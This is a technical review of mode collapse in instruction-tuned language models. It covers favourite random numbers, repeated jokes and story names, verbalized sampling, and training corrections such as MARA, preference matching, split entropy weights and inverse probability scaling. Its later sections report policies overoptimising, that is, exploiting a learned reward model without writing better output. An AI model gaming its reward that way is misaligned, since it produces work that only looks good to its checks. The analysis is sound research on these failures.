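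Other decoding settings are not the main cause either. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated open models' number choices directly from their probabilities instead of sampling them. Top-p sampling, a common setting that drops the least likely tokens, typically moved only another 3.5% of the probability away from an even spread.

### Where the favourite numbers come from

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether 42 was the most likely response of GPT-4o's reference model, because the company has not released that model. Researchers can compare an open model with its base model, but often not with the SFT model that served as its reference.

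In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions of it. They asked each for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base model's most common answer was 7, by a small margin. The tuned versions also favoured 7, but much more strongly, and Meta's instruction-tuned version gave it most of the time. Here tuning exaggerated a preference the base model already had.

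Ansari's wider comparison shows that this account is incomplete. He computed the probability of every integer from 1 to $N$, for values of $N$ up to 100, in 15 pairs of base and tuned models. For each integer, he added the probabilities of its usual spellings, each multiplied by the probability that the model stops there, so that the start of "17" does not count as "1". Tuning made the distribution less even in all 15 pairs. The base version of Gemma 3 4B was fairly close to even for numbers up to 30, while the tuned version gave 17 with a probability that rounds to 1.

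Some of the tuned models' tendencies exaggerated those of their base models. Base models typically gave the endpoints, 1 and $N$, 0.3 to 0.6 times as often as an average number between them, and tuned models almost never gave them. The tuned models also had new tendencies. Excluding the endpoints, base models gave multiples of 10 about as often as an even spread would, but tuned models gave them at most about an eighth as often. Sharpening cannot explain why so many tuned models would rarely give round numbers that their base models did not disfavour.

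The most likely number also differed among the tuned models. For ranges longer than 1 to 10, no number was the most likely in more than 42% of the tests on tuned models. From base to tuned model, the probability of 17 rose in ten of the 15 pairs and fell in five. As in the 2022 case of "97", tuning did more than sharpen the base model's distribution, but here the base models are known and the probabilities are exact. The base models' prompts included two worked examples before the question, while the tuned models were given a chat prompt, so part of the difference may come from the format.

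Jang and colleagues isolated the effect of tuning more cleanly. They took the difference between a tuned model's weights and its base model's, and added varying amounts of it to the base model while keeping the prompt fixed. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the requested distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B, the error rose from 0.20 with none of the update to 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. For OLMo-2, it rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. More pretraining on code did not increase the error. This is good evidence that instruction tuning causes the loss of randomness, but total variation distance does not show whether the model's most likely option stayed the same.

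### Jokes and metaphors

*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a 2023 test by Jentzsch and Kersting in which more than 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25. Such repetition can occur without reinforcement learning. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten jokes from a model after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and seven are versions of two jokes, one about atoms and one about a chicken at a séance.

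Fine-tuned models plausibly imitate the base model when they tell jokes, because people repeat famous jokes word for word and the base model's training data will contain many copies. But neither source compares the jokes with a base model's, and the same jokes could also be common in the SFT examples.

Different companies' models also give similar responses. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. It measured how similar the responses' embeddings were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between responses from a single model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

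Those figures need a better baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this baseline doesn't explain all of the convergence.

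Direct counts show that models often repeat the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% included a river. In responses from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% did. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study measured how often people choose it, so the models may have exaggerated a preference learned from human writing or kept it roughly as it was. *Artificial Hivemind* suggests that shared training data or text generated by other models may explain why models give similar responses, but it could not test either explanation because most developers do not disclose their data.

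### Elias and the lighthouse

The best evidence that a repeated answer came from later training data rather than pretraining concerns short stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. Just over half contained a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias.

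They then looked for these words in the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four models whose data is public. The table shows occurrences per million words.

| | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

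The name Elias is 13 times as common in the post-training stories as in the pretraining ones, and Elara is 90 times as common. This suggests that the base model did not favour these names and that the model learned them during tuning. The evidence is weaker for the lighthouse, which is only about twice as common in the post-training stories.

Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or 3.9%, contained any of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the data cannot explain the pattern. They speculate that tuning steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, leaving the harmless ones. Such filtering would preserve the relative odds of the remaining stories. But to raise the share from 3.9% to 88.3% by filtering alone, tuning would have to rule out more than 99% of the other stories.

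However, 3.9% may be the wrong starting point for "Write a story". Most of the post-training stories come from real users' conversations with chatbots, and many are fan fiction, whose characters already have names. A better starting point would be how often the words appear in stories that answer similarly open requests. That share is probably higher, because Hamilton and Mimno found the words particularly concentrated in generic fiction, but they did not measure it.

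The share of stories with these words also rose, from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. The DPO figure covers only the preferred responses. If the rejected responses contained the words just as often, DPO would not have directly rewarded using them.

The data explanation is compatible with imitation of the reference model. SFT could have introduced a preference for the name Elias, and the later stages, which use the SFT model as their reference, could then have exaggerated it. Sampling stories from Olmo 3's public checkpoints would test this, and retraining without the 3,053 stories would show whether they are the source of the preference.

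A single shared dataset is unlikely to explain every favourite name. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models and found that the favourites varied by model and language. On average, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time, as if the model chose evenly among 14 names. Banning the common names moved the concentration to new ones, much as GPT-4o switched from 42 to 37. The ban also more than halved the share of names that real people have.

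### Verbalized sampling

A model that always tells the same joke may still be able to produce others. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues asked a model for a joke about coffee five times and got the same joke each time. When they asked for five jokes in a single response, each with its probability, they got five different ones.

Their explanation starts from the typicality bias they found in preference labels. They believe this bias pushes a tuned model towards the base model's most likely response to each prompt. If the prompt asks for one joke, that response is a single familiar joke, but if it asks for several jokes with probabilities, the response is a distribution of jokes, which they expect to resemble the one the base model learned in pretraining.

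The table compares this method with asking for one response at a time and with asking for a plain list. The first three rows measure diversity by the distance between embeddings. In the next three, people rated how much the two responses in a pair differed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The last row covers 40 questions such as "Name a US state" and gives the share of known correct answers that appeared in 100 responses.

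| | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Correct answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, increased the diversity of creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. For jokes and factual questions, asking for a list without probabilities achieved about nine-tenths of the gain or more. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories, where human raters saw only a small benefit from plain lists.

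These results show that tuning had not erased the alternatives, since an ordinary prompt could bring them out. The same was true at each stage of tuning in a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. When the model wrote one poem at a time, its diversity score fell from 20.8% after SFT to 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed at about 30%, still below the base model's 45.4%.

When a model writes five answers in one response, it can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them, so variety among the answers does not show that a tuned model still has the base model's distribution. West and Potts found this effect when they asked for ten random numbers at once. The tuned models' numbers became much more evenly distributed overall, but their sequences most often had no repeats, whereas truly random sequences most often had three.

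Zhang and colleagues' strongest evidence for a link to pretraining comes from asking models to name a US state. When asked directly, models mostly named California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to list states with probabilities, the probabilities averaged over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public pretraining dataset (a KL divergence of 0.12). However, Anthropic has not released Claude's base model, so outside researchers can't check whether it named states at those rates, and a tuned model could estimate how often people mention each state even if its base model did not.

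Stated probabilities also differ between models. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely various travellers were to fly to each of 300 US airports. Each model's top choices soon stabilised over repeated requests, but the models disagreed with each other, even within one family. Llama models of different sizes agreed on the five most likely airports less than 13% of the time. If the answers recovered what the models had learned from pretraining, models from the same family should agree more than this.

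Mozo Quesada and colleagues used verbalized sampling to name characters. A model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. This method, combined with a running count that penalises names already used, reduced the chance of two characters sharing a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. The method achieved most of that reduction without the count. It controls only names, so the stories could still all have the same setting, such as a lighthouse.

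### When concentration is useful and when it does harm

*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that mode collapse might even be desirable for safety. Pretraining penalises a model much more for giving a low probability to something people write than for giving some probability to text nobody would write, so pretrained models sometimes produce such text. RLHF does roughly the opposite, penalising responses people would not approve of without requiring the model to produce everything people would say. The paper considers inhuman output the more serious problem when the goal is to predict what humans would do.

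The factual questions give a small example of this benefit. When models gave one answer at a time, they were essentially always right, while about 4% of the answers from lists were wrong. But the argument only supports removing bad responses, not preferring one good response over the others, and a model that always gives the same human answer is a poor predictor of people who disagree. The paper also treats collapse as a warning sign, because RLHF with a KL penalty should not produce it at the optimum, and the tuned model may differ from that optimum in more harmful ways.

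West and Potts found that tuning made models worse at games that reward unpredictability. They had models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see their probabilities and chose the move most likely to win. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's tuned version won 17% and lost 67%. In a game where the model had to pick a hiding place, the base model escaped 75% of the time and the tuned version 31%.

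Repetitive output also makes worse training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems each, then fine-tuned smaller models on solutions to them. The smaller models' average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 32.8% to 30.6% when the problems had been requested one at a time, but rose to 36.1% when they had been generated with verbalized sampling.

Mode collapse does the clearest harm in simulated surveys, because the researcher wants to measure the spread of answers. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from US opinion surveys as 100 invented respondents, each with a stated age, sex, race, education, income and party. They then repeated a sample of the questions 50 times for the same respondent, and in 57% of cases the answer never changed. A real person may also answer consistently, but the combined answers were far from the real results.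 The average total variation distance was 0.46, so nearly half of the simulated respondents would have had to answer differently to match them. Matching the simulated respondents to the people who took each survey did not help.

Asking the model once for the percentage of people who would choose each answer reduced the error to 0.22. For studies that need individual respondents, varying the wording of the question and the order of the options reduced the error to 0.36. Both methods still depend on how accurately the model represents the population, which a researcher cannot check without a real survey.

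## Corrections that change the target distribution

Under a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the reference model's odds among responses with equal reward. Better optimisation therefore cannot make those odds more even, but changing the reward or the penalty can. Methods that do this differ in how much of the reference model's influence they remove, and the more they remove, the more the result depends on an accurate reward.

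### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

Two responses are equally likely at the optimum if the one that the reference model finds less likely earns a higher reward, by exactly β times the gap in log-probability. GX-Chen and colleagues use this condition in Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adds the missing amount to the reward of every good response:

$$\bar r(y) = \begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } r(y) < \tau \\ r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) & \text{if } r(y) \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

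A response counts as good if its reward is at least τ. The anchor, $z$, is the good response with the highest probability under the reference model. In each batch of samples, the algorithm finds the anchor, replaces the rewards of the good samples and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update. Training already computes the log-probabilities for the KL penalty, so the method adds almost no computation.

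In the example with correct answers A, B and C and wrong answer D, the anchor is A. At β = 0.1, A's reward stays at 1, B's becomes 1 + 0.1 × ln 5 = 1.16, and C's becomes 1 + 0.1 × ln 25 = 1.32. The best policy then gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each and D a probability of about 0.00001. The three correct answers remain equally likely at any other β.

MARA also ignores differences in quality above the threshold τ, so the choice of τ determines which differences in reward matter. If B's original reward were 1.1 and τ were 1, B's new reward would still be 1.16, and B would no longer take nearly all the probability at a small β. If τ were 1.05, only B would count as good, and it would again take nearly all the probability.

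Unlike a correctness check, a learned reward model has no obvious threshold, so for chat training GX-Chen and colleagues set τ at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. They write on their project page that the new target stays close to the reference where there are no good solutions. This is true of a fixed threshold, but a percentile threshold labels some responses as good even when the whole batch is poor.

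GX-Chen and colleagues also show what MARA does to the penalty. For a good response, the reward minus the KL penalty becomes

$$r(z) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}.$$

Among good responses, only $\pi(y)$ varies, so for them the KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus. The ordinary penalty still applies to responses below the threshold.

This makes individual strings of text equally likely, so an answer with fifty times as many acceptable wordings as another gets fifty times the probability. Long responses also get large bonuses because their total probability is low. At β = 0.1, a correct response that is 36 nats less likely than the anchor gets a bonus of 3.6, more than three times the reward for being correct.

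The proof of the equal split assumes the usual reverse KL. With a forward KL penalty, the same augmented rewards would overshoot and give C about 76% at β = 0.1. A second version of the algorithm avoids this by also replacing each good response's reference probability with the anchor's.

MARA changes the optimum of the training objective but barely affects the first updates. On the first gradient step in the example, A's logit still rises 3.4 times as much as B's, compared with five times under the original rewards. A policy that always answered A would fall short of the new optimum by only β ln 3, or about 0.001 at β = 0.001. Even so, many MARA runs learned a nearly even split on the task of generating either 1 or 2, with about the same accuracy as standard training. All but one of the standard runs had settled on a single number.

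The results for chat are less clear. GX-Chen's team trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 user prompts with a learned reward model. They added MARA to RLOO, an algorithm that compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the other samples from the same prompt. After training, they sampled ten responses to each prompt in a separate test set and scored them with a second reward model.

| | Score from second reward model | Variety of word sequences | Embedding distance | Distinct answers out of 10 |
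|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA increased the variety of wording and raised the second model's score, but it did not increase the distance between meanings as measured by embeddings. The count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so the gain with the reverse KL could easily be due to chance. The gain with the forward KL is about twice the standard error of the difference.

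In drug design, researchers look for many different molecules that score well on simulated binding and ease of synthesis. GX-Chen's team added MARA to REINVENT, an established method for this, and allowed 10,000 reward evaluations per run. In the four main comparisons, MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct molecules above the required score. Those comparisons used one value of sigma, a parameter that weights the reward against the original model. At twice that value, plain REINVENT found more molecules in three of the four comparisons, so the benefit is small and depends on tuning.

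### Preference matching

If 70% of raters prefer tea and 30% prefer coffee, Xiao and colleagues want the model to recommend tea 70% of the time, whatever its reference model favoured. This requires a policy proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. They looked for a term $R(\pi(y))$ which, when added to the reward, makes this policy the optimum. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$r(y) + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) + \lambda = 0.$$

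At the desired policy, $r(y)$ equals $\log \pi(y)$ plus a constant. Substituting this leaves $(\pi R)' = -\log \pi + \text{constant}$, and integrating gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The two constants do not affect the optimum. The average of $-\log \pi$ is the policy's entropy, so preference matching maximises reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy and no reference model.

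With the original rewards of 1 and 0, A, B and C would each get 30% in the example, and D, the wrong answer, would get 11%. Under the logistic model of raters, a reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference, so the policy gives D probability as though a minority of raters preferred it. Dividing the rewards by 0.1 would give the correct answers a third each and nearly eliminate D. Xiao and colleagues recommend matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

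Preference matching failed when applied directly to language models. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344 after preference matching, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF, and its output did not read like natural language. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48.

This happens because nonsense strings vastly outnumber sensible ones. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. Even if 10³⁰ of them were sensible, there would be about 10⁶⁴ nonsense strings for each sensible one. To make sensible text more likely than nonsense, the reward model would have to score nonsense about 147 points lower, and nobody trains reward models to do that. The standard KL penalty avoids the problem because the reference model already gives nonsense almost no probability.

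Xiao's team therefore introduced a conditional version, which brings the reference back for responses it considers improbable. With a minimum probability $m$, the term subtracted from the reward is

$$\begin{cases} \log \pi(y) & \text{if } \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \ge m \\ \log \dfrac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} & \text{if } \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) < m. \end{cases}$$

Among responses above the minimum, relative probabilities match the reward model's preferences. The probability of a response below the minimum is still multiplied by its reference probability, which can hurt rare good answers. With $m$ = 0.05 and the rewards divided by 0.1, A and B get 49.5% each in the example, but C gets only 1%, compared with 2% under the reference and 3% under standard RLHF.

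The experiments used minimum probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5. Almost no whole response is that probable, so these values make sense only for single tokens. Applied to each token, the rule doesn't penalize choosing one common continuation over another, but it still applies the full reference penalty to a rare word.

To test the method, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses and measured how much the model's relative probabilities for each pair differed from the reward model's preferences. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with unscaled rewards.

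| | Divergence from preferences | Perplexity | Length (tokens) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Conditional, $m$ = 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.08 | 227 | 0.96 |
| Conditional, $m$ = 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 |
| Conditional, $m$ = 0.1 | 1.71 | 10.73 | 256 | 0.56 |

The divergence fell by up to 30%, and by 41% for OPT-1.3B, but the responses more than doubled in length. An entropy bonus could cause the longer responses, because each additional token can add entropy. But the reported entropy fell, so this experiment does not show that the method made the model's output more varied. It also did not test whether the model gave each opinion in proportion to its support.

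### Separate weights for entropy and for the reference

The KL penalty combines two terms, which one can weight separately. One rewards entropy, and the other charges the policy for producing responses that the reference finds unlikely. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, propose maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] + \omega H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)],$$

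where ω is the weight on entropy. (They call it α, which here already stands for typicality bias.) The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\omega}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\omega}\right).$$

Standard RLHF sets ω = β. Setting β to zero and ω to 1 gives preference matching. Values in between keep the reference model but raise its probabilities to a power below 1.

| ω | β | Exponent on reference | A | B | C | D |
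|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.00002 |

Raising ω makes the probabilities of the correct answers more even, but it also weakens the reward, so D becomes more likely. Lowering β instead gives the same balance among the correct answers without making D more likely. A remains the most likely answer in every row. Splitting the penalty reduces the differences in probability that come from the reference model, but never reverses them when rewards are equal.

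It also doesn't stop a small difference in reward from deciding the outcome when ω is small, whereas MARA prevents this as long as all the responses are above its threshold.

An exponent below 1 could cancel the exaggeration caused by typicality bias. If raters add α log $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the true quality of a response, the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{(\alpha+\beta)/\omega}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\omega}\right).$$

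With α = 0.05 and ω = β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.5, the value of γ that gave A 91% in the earlier example. Raising ω to 0.15 or lowering β to 0.05 brings the exponent back to 1, which restores 81% for A, 16% for B and 3% for C. Removing the reference model's influence completely would require β = −α, which penalizes responses that are likely under the reference model.

Long responses may need only a tiny correction. For responses of 200 tokens, the HelpSteer estimate implied a γ of only 1.03 at β = 0.1, which an ω of 0.103 would offset. Slocum and colleagues tested values of ω up to 11 times β, so their method mostly flattens preferences that the reference model already had.

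They implemented it as a small change to the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\omega \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

The optimal trained policy is the standard DPO policy at a temperature of ω/β, applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. This avoids the main problem with ordinary high-temperature sampling, in which one bad token can ruin the rest of a response. When Slocum's team asked for stories about a doctor, a DPO model kept using the name Amelia. At a token temperature of 1.4, the names varied, but some stories broke down into fragments of code. The model trained with ω = 2β also varied the names and produced far fewer such errors.

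For a broader test, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences and compared three measures of quality with three measures of variety. In all nine combinations, the new loss gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. It also beat more careful sampling methods, such as top-p, in six of the nine. Quality eventually declined as ω rose, though the text did not become mostly nonsensical even at the highest settings.

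In mathematics, the new method helped only on hard problems with many attempts. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, the new method with 128 attempts beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. It also made the model's confidence in multiple-choice answers match its accuracy better, with little or no loss of accuracy. Unlike an ordinary temperature setting, ω is fixed during training, so changing the trade-off means training another model.

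Setting ω to 1 would make the policy follow the raters' split, apart from the reference model's remaining influence. Slocum and colleagues found that smaller values worked better and suggest noisy labels may be why. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their dataset, and much of that disagreement may be error, which a policy that matched the split would reproduce.

### Inverse probability scaling

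A policy-gradient update favours common answers because the policy samples them more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* removes this advantage by dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome, $r(o)/p(o)$. Samples that end in the same answer, such as the same molecule, count as one outcome however the policy reached it.

The average of $r(o)/p(o)$ over the policy's samples is just the sum of all the rewards, which no policy can change. The method works because training treats $p(o)$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The logits then change at the rate

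$$\frac{d\theta_o}{dt} = r(o) - p(o)\sum_{o'} r(o'),$$

which is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. This is also the update for supervised training on outcomes weighted by their rewards, and it minimises a forward KL divergence to a fixed target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes a related method, which builds a target distribution over each group of samples and approximates forward KL minimisation towards it.

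The next table applies one step of size 1 to the example.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Change in logit, ordinary policy gradient | +0.19 | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.24 |
| Change in logit, inverse scaling | −0.50 | +0.70 | +0.94 | −1.14 |
| After one step of inverse scaling | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Final distribution | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

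Although A is correct, it starts losing probability at once because it already has more than a third. MARA leads to the same final distribution, but its first step still favours A.

In practice $p(o)$ is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling a group of responses to a prompt and counting how often each outcome appears. It divides each reward by that frequency, then runs a standard GRPO update. A lower limit on the frequency prevents extremely large rewards.

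The paper tests the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. The table shows the share of those answers that appeared in samples from the trained model.

| | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| Inverse scaling | 44% | 90% | 61% |

These are the largest improvements reported for any of the four methods. But the causal-graph result was sensitive to settings, ranging from 18% with groups of four to 44% with groups of 16. Larger groups did not consistently do better.

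The molecule results depend on a weak baseline, although they look equally strong. On one drug-design task, inverse scaling found 1,580 molecules above the stricter score, compared with 418 for REINVENT. GX-Chen's team found 1,614 with their REINVENT baseline, on a task with the same name and the same budget of 10,000 evaluations. The two implementations may differ in other ways, but the nearly fourfold improvement is weak evidence of how the method would compare with a well-tuned baseline.

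Inverse scaling also requires a way to recognise when two responses are the same outcome, which is easy for molecules and final answers but hard for stories. If every story counts as unique, they all have the same frequency, so inverse scaling raises every reward by the same factor and GRPO's normalisation cancels the change. It also doesn't preserve variety within an outcome. In a grid experiment, the policy reached both goals about equally often but settled on a few routes to each.

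Making probability proportional to reward causes other problems. If three good outcomes earn 1 and a thousand poor ones earn 0.01, the poor ones together get 77% of the probability. The zero point of the reward also matters. Adding 10 to every reward in the earlier example would give each correct answer 26% and D 23%, although the differences in reward would not change. Human comparisons determine only these differences, so the method suits correctness checks much better than learned reward models.

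### When the reward is wrong

A method that raises the probability of unlikely good responses also raises that of unlikely bad ones if the reward scores them as good. Suppose the reference model in the example can also make a hundred different errors, each with a probability of 0.0001, and D's probability falls to 0.37 to compensate. A faulty check gives all hundred errors a reward of 1. The table shows the optimum for each method.

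| Method | A, B and C combined | Accepted errors combined |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Conditional preference matching, $m$ = 0.05, rewards divided by 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Split weights, ω = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 53.7% | 46.1% |
| MARA, β = 0.1 | 2.9% | 97.1% |
| Preference matching, rewards divided by 0.1 | 2.9% | 97.1% |
| Inverse scaling, each error a separate outcome | 2.9% | 97.1% |

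The standard penalty keeps these errors rare for the same reason it keeps C rare. Three of the methods treat all accepted responses equally, and the hundred errors outnumber the three correct answers. If inverse scaling grouped all the errors into one outcome, their combined probability would be 25%. Conditional preference matching does best here because it lets the reference model determine the probabilities of rare responses, but it also reduces C to 1%.

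Real training would approach these optima slowly, since the policy must sample an error before it can learn from it, but the signal is strong once it does. MARA would give one of these errors a reward of 1.85, compared with 1 for A. With inverse scaling and a group of 16, an error that appeared once would receive 16, while a correct answer that appeared eight times would receive 2. The paper on inverse scaling acknowledges that more diversity can preserve undesirable outcomes if the reward favours them or penalises them too little.

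Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested what happens when an entropy bonus replaces the reference model. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise online posts. The objective was a learned reward plus an entropy bonus, which was divided by the summary's length. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the summaries with human-written ones.

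At a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, the smaller model overoptimised at every strength of the entropy bonus, exploiting the reward model instead of writing better summaries. At a learning rate ten times lower, it reached win rates of about 50%, compared with 30–35% before reinforcement learning. But it did about as well without the entropy bonus, so the better results were due to the lower learning rate.

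No run of the larger model with an entropy bonus improved on the starting model, even at a learning rate 20 times lower than one that worked with a KL penalty. Much stricter limits on the size of each update did not help. Entropy rose in the runs that overoptimised and stayed stable or fell in the successful ones, so a model can become more random while exploiting its reward model.

The experiments do not prove that the entropy bonus caused the exploitation. Removing the reference model also removes a safeguard against exploitation, and entropy may have risen because the model drifted into text that the reward model scores inaccurately. Çağatan and Akgün also tried penalising entropy, which prevented overoptimisation in the smaller model but was unstable in the larger one. Neither rewarding nor penalising entropy was therefore a good substitute for the reference model.

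They also show that SimPO, the variant of DPO without a reference model, optimises a form of the same entropy objective on fixed pairs of responses. SimPO often performs well, and they suggest that the fixed data and SimPO's target margin between the two responses keep it stable. However, in Li and colleagues' *ECHO* experiments, SimPO's outputs deteriorated with longer training.

These failures are most relevant to preference matching without the conditional rule and to split weights with β close to zero. They are also a concern for MARA, which replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus for the highest-scoring responses, the ones most likely to be exploiting a learned reward model. MARA's chat experiment showed no sign of this, since scores from the second reward model rose. However, both reward models came from the same developer, Skywork, and could share some mistakes.

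## Corrections that change the reference, the gradient or the training pairs

Other methods keep the basic form of the reward but change the reference model, the gradient on rejected responses, or the choice of responses to compare. Most were designed to improve scores or stabilize training. Few of their developers measured variety, so the effect on variety often has to be inferred from the loss or from changes in log-probability.

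### Scaling the reference in DPO

The reference model enters the DPO loss on a pair only through $c$, the number of nats by which it favours the rejected response. Chen and colleagues multiplied this number by a factor, written $s$ here:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} + s\,c\right]\right)$$

Standard DPO has $s = 1$. At $s = 0$ the reference disappears from the loss, although training still starts from it. The loss is the same as Slocum and colleagues', with $s$ equal to their β/ω, so the best policy raises the reference's probabilities to the power $s$. If the reference's odds between two equally good answers are 25 to 1, the best policy's odds are 5 to 1 at $s = 0.5$ and 625 to 1 at $s = 2$.

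The factor also changes how strongly each pair influences training. The table shows this weight, which is at most 1, for a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly by 50 nats, at β = 0.1.

| $s$ | Gradient weight at the start | Gradient weight when the ranking reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

Without the reference term, training pushes hardest on the pairs that the reference ranks wrongly and keeps pushing until well after their order reverses.

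Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of $s$, from 0 to 2, and kept the best model for each. They measured ranking accuracy and win rate, with GPT-4 judging the models' responses to 500 training prompts. At values of 1.25 and above, ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together. At lower values, which weaken the reference term, the models moved further from the reference, and higher ranking accuracy came with a lower win rate. The researchers speculate that widening the margin this far damages writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining.

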